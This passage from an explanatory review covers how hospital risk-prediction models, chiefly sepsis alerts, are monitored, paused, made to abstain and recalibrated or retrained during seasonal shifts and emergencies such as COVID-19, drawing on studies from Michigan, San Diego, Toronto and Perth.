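A seasonal shift can still be harmful, because the model may underestimate risk every winter. Seasonal expectations are useful for judging inputs and alert rates, but calibration has the same standard all year, which is that the predicted risks should add up to the number of patients who have the outcome. A hospital can track the difference between these totals on a CUSUM chart without a reference period to set the expected value.

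### When treatment makes a correct alert look false

These accuracy checks assume that the alert doesn't affect the outcome. But hospitals use alerts to prompt staff to act, and successful treatment can prevent the predicted event. The alert then counts as false. Feng and colleagues study this effect, which researchers call performativity, in a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high predicted risk by arranging a follow-up appointment.

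Suppose the model flags 100 patients whose risk is 40% without follow-up and 20% with it, and doctors choose at random whom to follow up. Follow-up then lowers the measured PPV below 40%, even though the model's estimate of the risk without follow-up is exactly right.

| Patients followed up | Returns among them | Returns among the others | Measured PPV | PPV corrected for follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
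| 20 | 4 | 32 | 36% | 40% |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 30% | 40% |
| 80 | 16 | 8 | 24% | 40% |

As doctors come to trust the model and follow up more patients, PPV falls from 36% to 24%. A monitor would report that the model is failing even though it is helping. If a hurricane closed clinics and cut follow-up from 80 patients to 20, PPV would rise from 24% to 36%, and the model would seem to improve while more patients returned to hospital.

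The correction in the last column uses only the patients without follow-up and weights each by one divided by the chance of not being followed up. When doctors follow up 80 of the 100, that chance is 0.2 and the weight is 5, so the 8 returns count as 40. Feng and colleagues propose two ways to obtain the chances. The hospital can assign follow-up at random with known probabilities, which can be higher for patients at high risk, or it can estimate the probabilities from doctors' past decisions, after an initial period in which it only records how they respond to the model. The second method fails if doctors rely on something that isn't in the records, such as how frail a patient looks. Both methods need some flagged patients to go without follow-up, and there may be fewer of these when the model is more accurate. With only 20 such patients, the corrected PPV has a standard error of about 11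 points.

A third method compares predicted risk with actual outcomes separately for treated and untreated patients, and looks for groups in which the predictions are too extreme. It requires a model that predicts risk both with and without treatment, but no treatment probabilities. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, a hospital can also avoid using these probabilities by monitoring only the patients who received standard care.

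Feng and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with a sudden shift after 500 patients. The uncorrected chart detected the shift fastest when it affected everyone, partly because measured PPV had already dropped when doctors started using the model. In other cases it was among the slowest. The third method was consistently the best of the corrected ones. Random assignment sped up detection only when the shift affected patients who had follow-up, because doctors would otherwise have chosen follow-up less often. The simulations included no seasonal changes or real hospital data.

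Alerts can also raise measured accuracy. In Bern, patients had a 74% chance of a new lactate test within four hours of an alarm for circulatory failure, and a 60% chance at comparable times without one. Noori and colleagues warn that the patient's decline may have caused both the alarm and the test. But if alarms do lead to more tests, and high lactate is part of the hospital's definition of circulatory failure, staff will find more cases among patients with alarms. Running a model silently, as in Amsterdam, avoids both problems. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends a silent trial before clinicians see any predictions, but the protection ends once the alerts go live.

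An emergency can also break the correction. Suppose a hospital has learned that 80% of flagged patients get follow-up, and a storm cuts this to 20%. If the hospital keeps the old weight of 5, then among 100 flagged patients, 32 returns in the 80 without follow-up count as 160, which gives an impossible PPV of 160%. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring doctors' treatment decisions when using estimated probabilities. Their third method doesn't have this problem, but it assumes that the records contain everything that affects both the doctor's decision and the outcome. In a storm, a blocked road could affect both without appearing in the records.

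## Pausing a model or letting it withhold a prediction

Confirming that a model has become less accurate can take weeks, and retraining it takes longer. But a hospital can, within hours, switch the alerts off, raise the score that triggers them, or limit the model to certain wards or patients. If the software allows it, the hospital can also let the model abstain, giving no prediction for cases unlike those in its training data.

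### What each measure does to the alerts

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients during an epidemic, 200 of them with a new virus. Bacterial sepsis affects 5% of the patients with the virus and 10% of the other 800. The hospital's sepsis alert catches 80% of cases in both groups. Among patients without sepsis, it also flags 60% of those with the virus and 10% of the others, because the virus causes fever and fast breathing. A higher threshold would reduce these false-alert rates to 40% and 2.5%, but would catch only 50% of sepsis cases.

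| | Alerts | Sepsis cases found, out of 90 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 258 | 72 | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 139 | 45 | 32% |
| No alerts for patients with the virus | 136 | 64 | 47% |
| Abstention for half of the virus patients | 197 | 68 | 35% |
| Alerts off | 0 | 0 | – |

Restricting the model works best here because the errors are concentrated in one group. But it requires a fast test for the virus, and it would help much less if the model had become inaccurate for all patients.

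Raising the threshold needs no such test, but the right emergency threshold differs between hospitals. In the 2026 validation of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare. A hospital would have to work out its own threshold from past records before an emergency. Wong and colleagues also recommend silencing repeat alerts, and they simulated doing so for eight hours after each alert. This reduces interruptions, and every flagged patient still gets a first alert.

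### The University of Michigan's pause

The University of Michigan switched its sepsis alerts off completely in April 2020. Nurses were the first to notice that the alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", according to Karandeep Singh, who headed the health system's Clinical Intelligence Committee and describes their reports in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI decided to stop using the model, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Wong and colleagues report in their study of alert counts that the pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. Across the 24 hospitals in that study, alerts first rose in the third week, which began 14 days after the first case, so Michigan's nurses may have had a week or two of extra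 alerts before the pause.

The hospital stopped the alerts but apparently kept the scores. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) analysed scores for adult patients there from October 2018 to December 2020, which includes the pause. A hospital can use scores hidden from clinicians to check whether a paused model's performance has recovered.

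The alerts later resumed. After the alert study appeared in November 2021, Singh spoke of the hospital's threshold of 6 in the present tense. According to the 2026 validation, version 1 triggered live alerts at Michigan until version 2 replaced it, apparently in November 2024. It is unclear when the alerts resumed or what evidence the committee used to decide.

The reason for a pause affects when it should end. If the alerts were correct but too many for the available staff, the hospital could have resumed them once staffing recovered. If fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis, the hospital would have needed evidence that the alerts were accurate again before resuming them.

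### The checklist for clinicians and committees

The letter on Michigan's pause includes a checklist of 14 questions about possible causes of shift. Three concern technology, six concern the patients and the setting, and five concern the behaviour of patients, staff and institutions. For most questions, it gives separate tasks to frontline clinicians and to the governing committee. These five questions are the most relevant to seasons and emergencies:

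| Possible cause | Clinicians report | The committee | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | Risks that look too high or too low at certain times of year | Checks performance for seasonal patterns | Retrain, or use different models at different times of year |
| New disease or other unexpected event | Models that the event may have affected | Monitors performance and keeps channels open for reports | Depends on the cause; may include switching the model off temporarily |
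| Disease becoming more or less common | Risks that are consistently too high or too low for some patients | Monitors diagnoses, accuracy and calibration | Recalibrate, or retrain if necessary |
| Changes in clinical practice | Small changes in how staff work | Asks hospital leaders about large changes | Retrain or redesign |
| New records software | Models that behave differently after an update | Checks inputs before the change, and inputs and outputs after it | Correct the link between records and inputs, or retrain |

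*Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model of deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the hospital changed its data software, because the new system recorded the same measurements differently. Correcting the inputs allowed the model to work with both systems. In another study, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time at which doctors ordered the test was more informative to a model than the result. Both problems could arise when staff switch to paper or ration tests in an emergency.

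Under the checklist, clinicians watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgement. This worked in Michigan because the extra alerts were obvious. It works less well when a model fails to flag patients, since a nurse can't easily notice a missing alert. The checklist also has no threshold at which a committee should switch a model off.

### How COMPOSER decides when to abstain

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, checks every hour whether a patient's data look familiar before it calculates a risk. If they don't, it marks the case as indeterminate. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares a new case with a set of known ones:

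1. The model reduces the weight of old measurements. A new value counts in full. At the setting from which training begins, a day-old value counts for about 54%.
2. A neural network compresses the patient's data into a list of 40 numbers, h.
3. The model compares h with two reference sets of M past cases each, one with sepsis and one without. The developers selected these cases by how much of their data was missing and how wrong the model had been about them.
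4. For each set, it calculates how unusual the new case is:

 η = −Σ cos(h, hⱼ)

The sum runs over all cases hⱼ in the set. The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and −1 when they are opposite, so a higher η means a more unusual case.

5. It calculates η for every reference case too, and then the share of them that are at least as unusual as the new one:

 p = (number of reference cases with η at least as high) / M

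6. If p is above 0.05 for either set, the model predicts the patient's risk. If p is 0.05 or less for both, it abstains.

Suppose each set has 1,000 cases. If 30 of the cases with sepsis and 12 of those without are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.012, and the model abstains. If instead 80 of the cases with sepsis are at least as unusual, the p-value for that set is 0.08 and the model makes a prediction.

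Because this test uses only the inputs, it can't detect concept shift. A patient with a new virus may closely resemble past patients with bacterial sepsis, so COMPOSER could fail to flag the case as unfamiliar and overestimate the risk. Abstention protects better against missing measurements and unusual combinations of values.

### Results on past records

Shashikumar and colleagues used records of 515,720 patients from UC San Diego and Emory, divided into three intensive care cohorts and three emergency department cohorts. They trained the model on 80% of the San Diego patients in the main dataset and tested it on the other 20%, on later San Diego patients and on Emory patients. The model abstained about half as often in hours counted as sepsis cases as in other hours.

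| Share of hourly predictions withheld | Hours without sepsis | Hours with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

In the median cohort, the model withheld every prediction in the relevant hours for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

At Emory, COMPOSER gave fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network with the same inputs. In intensive care, its rate was 0.043 per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for the simpler network. For a unit with 20 patients, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency department, COMPOSER's rate was 78% lower.

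It is unclear how much of this came from abstention, because COMPOSER also differs from the simpler network in how it handles old measurements. Another reason for doubt is that PPV in intensive care at Emory rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If false alarms fell by 85%, correct alarms must have fallen by nearly as much, unless the two measures count alarms differently.

COMPOSER had mixed results compared with Epic's model at San Diego. In intensive care, it gave 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, the false alarm rates were almost equal, at 0.047 and 0.050 per patient per hour, and Epic's model had a higher PPV, 35.9% compared with 20.8%. But COMPOSER's alerts in the emergency department came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before the order for antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

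The test on later patients ran from August 2019 to February 2020, ending just before the pandemic. The model's stable accuracy over those months shows little about how often it would have abstained in April 2020.

### Results in live use

UC San Diego turned on the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER for nurses in its two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers its use until the end of April 2023. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and chose to notify a doctor immediately in more than half of cases.

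During these months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends had predicted 11.4%, so Boussina and colleagues estimate that mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), equivalent to 22 fewer deaths.

Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall accounts for only 0.8 points of that estimate. The other 1.1 points come from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the period was mostly winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse, but the result depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the season. The study was not randomised, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. The main text doesn't report how often the live model abstained.

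### The cost of switching alerts off

The harm from pausing a model depends on how much it was helping. If the San Diego estimate is right, switching COMPOSER off for a month would lead to four or five additional deaths, with a plausible range of about one to eight. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, which covered 6,877 patients at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. That study wasn't randomised either, and clinicians may have responded fastest to the patients they could help most.

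Michigan probably lost much less by pausing version 1 of the Epic model. Kamran and colleagues tested its scores on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. AUROC was 0.87 when they counted all scores up to discharge, but many of those scores came after doctors had started tests or treatment. When they counted only the scores from before that point, AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. PPV was 5%, so a patient with an alert was hardly more likely to develop sepsis than the average patient.

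The model had performed poorly before the pandemic too. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes an analysis of Michigan admissions from December 2018 to October 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all patients. Neither analysis compares patients' outcomes with the alerts on and off, so the pause's effect on patients remains unknown.

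An emergency can make pausing a model more harmful or less harmful. Overstretched staff are more likely to overlook a patient who is getting worse, which makes a good alert more valuable. But an alert helps only if someone has time to answer it, and false alerts take time away from other patients.

### The cost of abstention

The evidence on the downsides of withholding predictions comes from ordinary conditions, when COMPOSER rarely withheld every prediction for a patient with sepsis. This could happen much more often during an epidemic or a computer outage, because these events bring unusual patients or missing measurements. Neither COMPOSER study measured how often it happens during such events.

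Abstaining can still be safer than predicting. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that a patient with many missing values may get a low score, which could falsely reassure staff. Staff who saw an indeterminate label would know that the score is unreliable. But in San Diego, the alert appears when a score passes the threshold, so a nurse may not be able to tell a case without a prediction from a low-risk one.

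Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat indeterminate cases differently from low-risk ones. They suggest sorting these cases by risk score and by the amount of missing data, so that the software could recommend further laboratory tests where those would help. Staff would find such recommendations hard to follow during a test shortage. They also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month and adjusting the model when that share rises, though daily tracking would be more useful in an emergency.

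### Stop rules, owners and fallback procedures

Recent advice on pausing models is general. Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend restricting or freezing automated use after an abrupt shift, but they don't set a threshold for doing so. The San Diego team does set limits, and checks biweekly whether COMPOSER's sensitivity and PPV have fallen below them. But crossing a limit triggers retraining, and the paper's main text doesn't say whether the alerts would stay on in the meantime.

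A stop rule needs a measure that staff can obtain quickly. For a sepsis model, clinicians could review patients' charts a day or two after the alerts to estimate positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct. For example, if PPV is normally 20%, the hospital might want to detect a fall to 10%.

| Charts reviewed | Pause if correct alerts number | Chance of a needless pause | Chance of detecting the fall |
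|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 or fewer | 2% | 43% |
| 100 | 12 or fewer | 3% | 80% |

At five minutes a chart, reviewing 100 charts takes a clinician more than eight hours. A limit on alerts per nurse requires no chart review and would have worked at Michigan, but it can't detect a model that has started to miss patients. A hospital could raise the alert threshold or silence repeat alerts as soon as alerts exceed the limit, and use chart review to decide whether to switch the model off.

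The rule also needs a named owner who can switch off the alerts at night or on a weekend without waiting for a committee to meet. Wong and colleagues consider any health system that uses alerts responsible for being able to assess and disable them quickly.

The fallback procedure should state who checks which patients, and how often, while the model is off. Returning to an older automatic rule may not help. Many of these rules use signs such as temperature, heart rate and breathing rate, so a virus that causes false alerts from the model would probably cause false alerts from the rule too. Scheduled checks by nurses avoid this problem, but a hospital may have enough staff to do them only on its highest-risk wards.

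To decide when to resume, the hospital can keep calculating scores in the background and repeat the chart review on the alerts staff would have received.

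## Updating a model during and after an event

If a model is still inaccurate several weeks into an event, the hospital has to change it, retire it or accept the errors. Changes range from multiplying every patient's predicted odds by one number to retraining the whole model. Smaller changes need fewer recorded outcomes and are easier to undo, but they correct for fewer kinds of shift.

| Method | What the hospital estimates anew | Can the ranking of patients change? |
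|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | One number | No |
| Recalibration with a slope | Two numbers | No |
| Refitting on recent records | Every parameter, from a short window | Yes |
| Refitting on all records | Every parameter, from the whole history | Yes |
| Continual learning | Every parameter, in small steps as data arrive | Yes |

### Correcting the intercept

A logistic regression adds a constant, the intercept, to a weighted sum of the patient's data. The result is the natural logarithm of the patient's odds, or logit. An intercept correction adds the same number a to every patient's logit, and it works for any model that predicts probabilities:

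logit(p′) = logit(p) + a, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original predicted risk and p′ the corrected one. Under label shift, if the outcome rate was r₀ in the training data and is r₁ now,

a = logit(r₁) − logit(r₀)

If the rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the overall odds rise from 0.042 to 0.087, a factor of 2.09, so a is 0.74. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has odds of 0.111, which become 0.232, a risk of about 19%. A prediction of 2% becomes 4%, and one of 50% becomes 68%. Doubling the risks instead would be nearly right for low-risk patients but would give a patient at 50% a risk of 100%.

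This correction does harm when the same doubling has a different cause. Suppose a model uses a single blood test. Among 1,000 ordinary patients, it correctly predicts a risk of 20% for the 120 with an abnormal result and 1.8% for the 880 with a normal one, for a total of 40 cases. The table shows three ways to reach 80 cases, and what happens in each if the hospital multiplies everyone's odds by 2.09.

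| Cause of the doubling | Test result | Patients | Actual cases | Original prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Abnormal | 140 | 48 | 28 | 48 |
| | Normal | 860 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Covariate shift | Abnormal | 340 | 68 | 68 | 117 |
| | Normal | 660 | 12 | 12 | 25 |
| Concept shift | Abnormal | 120 | 24 | 24 | 41 |
| | Normal | 880 | 56 | 16 | 33 |

Under covariate shift, more patients have abnormal results, but a given result carries the same risk as before. The original predictions were already right, so the correction wrongly raises the predicted total from 80 cases to about 141. In the last case, a new disease that the test can't detect adds 40 cases among patients with normal results, and the correction also raises the predicted risk for the wrong patients.

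It is safer to choose the value of a that makes the corrected predictions add up to the actual number of cases. Under covariate shift, a is then 0 and the predictions don't change. Under concept shift, the total is right, but the corrected model still predicts 44 cases among patients with abnormal results, where there are 24. Comparing predicted and actual cases within each patient group would reveal this error.

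Estimating even one number takes some data. If 40 of 500 recent patients have the outcome, the rate is 8% and the estimated factor is 2.09, but with sampling error the true factor could be between about 1.5 and 2.9. The corrected risk for the patient at 10% could then be between 14% and 24%.

### Recalibration with a slope

A fuller recalibration also multiplies the logit by a slope b:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

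A slope below 1 makes the predictions less extreme. With an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 0.7, a risk of 10% becomes 18%, a risk of 90% becomes 82%, and a risk of 50% stays the same. This helps when the inputs have become less informative, such as when fever no longer distinguishes bacterial sepsis from a viral infection. The ranking of patients stays the same as long as b is above 0, so AUROC doesn't change.

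The clearest evidence on recalibration in an epidemic comes from *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability over time* (2022), which tested two models that predict death in hospital among patients admitted with suspected COVID-19. Researchers had developed NOCOS on 12,163 patients at 12 hospitals around New York and COPE on 5,831 patients at four large Dutch hospitals. These patients came to hospital between March and August 2020, and the test patients came between September and December. The E-statistic measures the gap between predicted and observed risk, and 0 is perfect.

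| | Deaths, first wave | Deaths, second wave | AUROC, second wave | E-statistic, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOCOS in New York | 21.0% | 10.1% | 0.77 | 5.1% |
| COPE in the Netherlands | 10.8% | 10.0% | 0.82 | 0.8% |
| NOCOS in the Netherlands | – | 10.0% | 0.81 | 4.0% |
| COPE in New York | – | 10.1% | 0.78 | 2.9% |

NOCOS systematically predicted too many deaths in New York, where it was developed. If the E-statistic is the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk, as it usually is, NOCOS predicted an average risk of about 15% in the second wave. Changes in its inputs would then account for about half of the fall in mortality, leaving recalibration to correct for the other half. Recalibrating the models increased net benefit substantially in New York and to a limited extent in the Netherlands.

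COPE hardly needed updating in the Netherlands, because Dutch mortality barely changed. The passage of a few months harmed predictions less than training on data from the extreme conditions in New York in spring 2020, as was done for NOCOS. When each model was applied in the other country, COPE overestimated mainly the higher risks and NOCOS mainly the lower ones. Adjusting the slope as well as the intercept can correct such patterns better than adjusting the intercept alone.

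Recalibration can't reverse every drop in PPV. For the veterans' CAN score that Kolla and colleagues studied, recalibrating for the fall in the outcome rate from 3.76% to 2.97% would lower a predicted risk of 20% to 16%. But the score flags the riskiest tenth of veterans, and the same veterans would remain in that tenth, so PPV would not change. For an alert with a fixed cut-off on predicted risk, recalibration changes who is flagged, and a hospital should calculate the new number of alerts before switching on the recalibrated model.

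### Refitting on recent or on all records

Refitting estimates every parameter again. The hospital picks the parameters θ that make the total penalty for wrong predictions as small as possible:

θ = the value that minimises Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)), summed over all patients i in the training data

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the predicted risk for a patient with data xᵢ, yᵢ is the actual outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. The method is the same whichever records the hospital uses. If D(t) stands for the records from month t, the two usual choices are

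recent records: D(t − W + 1) ∪ … ∪ D(t)

all records: D(1) ∪ … ∪ D(t)

where W is the length of the window. Suppose the outcome rate was 4% for ten years and has been 8% for two months. The average over all records is 4.07%, so a refit on all of them would hardly notice the change unless the model has the date as an input. A two-month window gives 8% and a four-month window 6%. But the short windows contain far fewer patients from whom to learn everything else.

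Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared training on recent data with training on all past data, using six sources of medical data. At each month or year, they trained one model on the latest four periods and another on all data up to then, and tested both on all later periods. They also trained on a random sample of the full history, the same size as the recent window, to separate the effect of the data's age from that of its quantity. Training on the full history worked best in many of the datasets, while a recent window worked better in others. Two of the sources cover COVID-19 month by month, one with 941,140 hospital patients across the United States and one with 35,293 patients in southwestern Pennsylvania. In Pennsylvania, 1,516 patients died within 90 days over two years, so a four-month window contains only about 250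 deaths on average.

The simulation probably overstates how useful recent data would be in practice. Zhou and colleagues add patients to the training data, along with their outcomes, in the period when the patients arrive. In March, a real hospital wouldn't know which of its February patients would die within 90 days. For the cancer registry in the same study, the outcome is five-year survival, so the latest usable records would be five years old.

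### Continual learning

Continual learning starts from the current parameters and moves them a little each time new data arrive:

new θ = old θ − η × G

G is the gradient, the direction in which errors on the new data grow fastest, so subtracting it reduces them. The step size η is small, and the hospital can repeat the step several times on the same data. With more repetitions, the model fits the new patients better but loses more of what it learned from earlier ones.

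Fine-tuning updates only part of the model and falls between recalibration and a full refit. In a neural network, a developer can freeze every layer except the last. The model then summarises each patient as before, and only the step that converts the summary into a risk changes.

### The Toronto study

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested continual learning through the start of the pandemic. Their data cover 143,049 patients at the same seven Toronto hospitals as their comparison of winter and summer patients, and the model again predicts death within two weeks. It is a neural network that makes a new prediction every 24 hours from 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and scans. The researchers trained it on patients from 2010 to 2018 and then replayed the period from March 2019 to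 August 2020, updating the model as a hospital might have done:

1. Each day, take the patients from the last 14 days. The average stay was just under two weeks.
2. Run them through the model and compare their predicted risks with those of earlier patients, using the maximum mean discrepancy test described above. The outcomes play no part.
3. If the test finds a shift, update the model.
4. Move the window forward by one day and repeat.

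The researchers chose this detector because it did best on artificial shifts, made by adding random noise to the data or swapping inputs. It found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one long period. With the 14-day window, it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

Subasri and colleagues compared three update rules. The first updates the model at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The other two update it only when the detector finds a shift, training either on the most recent 7 to 270 days of data or on all data so far. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Training on all patients worked better than training only on those for whom the model's prediction had been correct, or only on those the model had flagged. The best detector settings were a p-value threshold of 0.01 and a sample of 1,000 hospital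 stays.

The article describes the best schedule as updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, "to account for label acquisition and reporting delays". This is hard to reconcile with its methods, which list no fixed interval longer than 60 days and treat the amount of data and the allowance for late outcomes as separate settings. The description may mean that each update used 120 days of data and left out the latest 60. The difference matters in an emergency. On the first reading, an update in mid-April 2020 would have used data from mid-February onwards, which includes the first weeks of the epidemic. On the second, it would have used data from mid-October to mid-February, before the first wave.

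The updated model did better than the locked one during the pandemic, but the size of the gain is unclear, so only the direction of the result is usable. The article reports an increase in AUROC of 0.44. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than chance, but the same article reports values between 0.75 and 0.87 for patients grouped by diagnosis.

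The eighteen-month test period contains one full winter, and each update used two to four months of data, about one season. A model updated on winter patients would therefore apply their risk patterns to patients the following summer, and the test period is too short to show how much this would harm performance. The best settings also seem to have been chosen on the same eighteen months used to report the gain, which tends to make a method look better than it would on new data. According to the paper, other hospitals would need to find their own settings.

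### How often to retrain

In the Perth children's hospital study, Williams and colleagues examined how often a model needs retraining. They used data from 409,307 emergency visits to simulate five years of use, comparing nine retraining intervals, from every week to every three years, with a model that was never retrained.

| Retraining | Average error, beds a day |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 2.61 |
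| Monthly | 2.73 |

At a hospital with about 38 admissions a day, retraining the model monthly instead of weekly added 0.16 beds a day to the error and used a quarter of the computing. Longer intervals made the bed estimates steadily worse. In 2024, the unchanged model was off by 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.79 for the model retrained weekly.

AUROC stayed stable at the longer retraining intervals while calibration got worse. This suggests that simple monthly recalibration might have achieved much of the benefit of retraining, with fewer ways to go wrong. The study didn't test this, because it only compared retraining intervals with one another.

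These averages don't show that the weekly model performed poorly in one quarter of 2021, when visits were most erratic. Frequent retraining helps less when data from the past week poorly predict which patients will come next.

Perth's schedule wouldn't suit the Toronto model. Emergency department staff know within hours whether a child was admitted, and 38 admissions a day add up to more than 1,100 a month. In Toronto, the outcome takes two weeks to observe, and the data from all seven hospitals included only about 1,100 patients a month, most of whom survived.

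### Updates that arrive after the event

Label delay can make an update worse than no update. Suppose an outcome takes 30 days to observe, and a hospital recalibrates its model at the start of each month using the latest month with complete outcomes. Predictions in March then rely on a model recalibrated with January data. Now suppose an event raises the outcome rate from 4% to 8% for three months.

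| Month | True rate | Locked model | Monthly recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, event begins | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| 4, event over | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 5 | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 6 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The locked model is wrong for three months and the updated one for four. If overestimating and underestimating are equally bad, updating helps only when the event lasts more than twice as long as the delay. With the two-month delay here, that means more than four months. For the veterans' 90-day outcome, a monthly schedule has a four-month delay, so the event would have to last more than eight months. With Perth's weekly retraining, an event of just over two weeks would be long enough.

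In months 4 and 5, the updated model makes predictions as if emergency conditions were normal. The NOCOS model had the same problem in the second wave. A hospital can avoid most of this error by storing the old model and returning to it as soon as the event ends, without waiting for outcomes to confirm the change. This is easy after a storm, when everyone knows the roads are open again, but much harder in an epidemic with several waves. An intercept correction is the easiest update to reverse because it is a single number outside the model.

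Training on whichever outcomes are already known shortens the delay but creates a different error. Suppose 100 patients with a new disease enter hospital in one week. Seven days later, 10 have died, 20 have gone home and 70 are still in bed, of whom 5 will die. The death rate among patients with a known outcome is 33%, but the true rate is 15%.

Recorded diagnoses can also be misleading early in an epidemic. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals had recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A model retrained on data from those months would greatly overestimate the danger of ordinary pneumonia.

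### Forgetting rare conditions

Updating a model on recent data can erase what it learned about patients who are missing from those data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For a condition that affects one in 2,000 patients, the full Toronto data would include about 70 cases, but a typical 60-day period would include only about one and would have a one-in-three chance of including none. A model refitted on those 60 days alone would lose what it had learned from earlier cases. Continual learning starts from the old parameters, so it keeps some of that information at first, but each step can erode it by changing parameters that the model uses for both common and rare patients.

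An emergency can make a common type of patient temporarily rare. When hospitals cancelled planned surgery in the spring of 2020, a model updated on data from the following weeks would have had few planned-surgery patients to learn from, and might have been less accurate for them when planned surgery resumed.

In Toronto, training for longer at each update led to forgetting and overfitting. Subasri and colleagues don't report which patients the model forgot.

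One remedy, replay, keeps a sample of old cases and mixes them into every update:

total error = (1 − λ) × average error on new patients + λ × average error on stored patients

When λ is 0.5, the two groups have equal influence regardless of how many patients are in each. The hospital can choose which cases to store, so it can make sure they include rare conditions and patients from every season.

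Whether a model should retain what it learned before a shift depends on how long the shift lasts. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, a general machine learning study, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) observe that the usual methods prioritize keeping old knowledge. A hospital needs that knowledge after a storm, when its usual patients return. After a lasting change, such as a new laboratory test, the stored cases teach the model a relation that no longer holds, so the hospital has to remove or correct them.

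### Learning from outcomes the model has changed

In the earlier example of follow-up appointments, successful treatment made correct alerts look false. If the hospital retrains the model on the same records, it builds this mistake into the model. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of returning to hospital without follow-up and a 20% risk with it, and doctors arrange follow-up whenever the predicted risk is at least 30%.

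| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Follow-up | Share who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| Second | 20% | No | 40% |
| Third | 40% | Yes | 20% |

Each version accurately fits the records collected under the previous one, but its predictions are wrong for the patients it is used on. Under every second version, people who need follow-up don't get it. Adding treatment as an input helps only if the training data include comparable treated and untreated patients, and here every patient in a given period received the same care. Keeping some records from before the model went live would provide that comparison, though those records become outdated.

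Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the dangers of continual learning, but their study couldn't measure them. It replayed old records, so the model's predictions never reached a doctor or affected a patient. The Perth study was also a simulation, so both studies leave out a problem that could grow with every update in real use.

### Uneven effects across patient groups

An update that improves predictions on average can make them worse for a minority of patients. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 4% risk for two groups, one of 9,000 patients and one of 1,000. An epidemic then raises the risk to 8% in the larger group only, so the overall rate becomes 7.6%. After a single intercept correction, the model predicts 7.6% for everyone. This is nearly right for the larger group but almost twice the true risk for the smaller one, whose predictions had been correct. A separate correction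 for the smaller group would be estimated from only 40 cases.

A shift can affect a model's performance more for some patient groups than for others. At one Toronto hospital, doctors began to order fewer BNP tests, which are blood tests for heart failure. The model's AUROC then fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.23 for those with mental or neurodevelopmental disorders. A change in the use of D-dimer tests, which help to rule out blood clots, lowered AUROC by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancer. Some of these groups may be small, but the losses are far larger than most of those in the pandemic studies.

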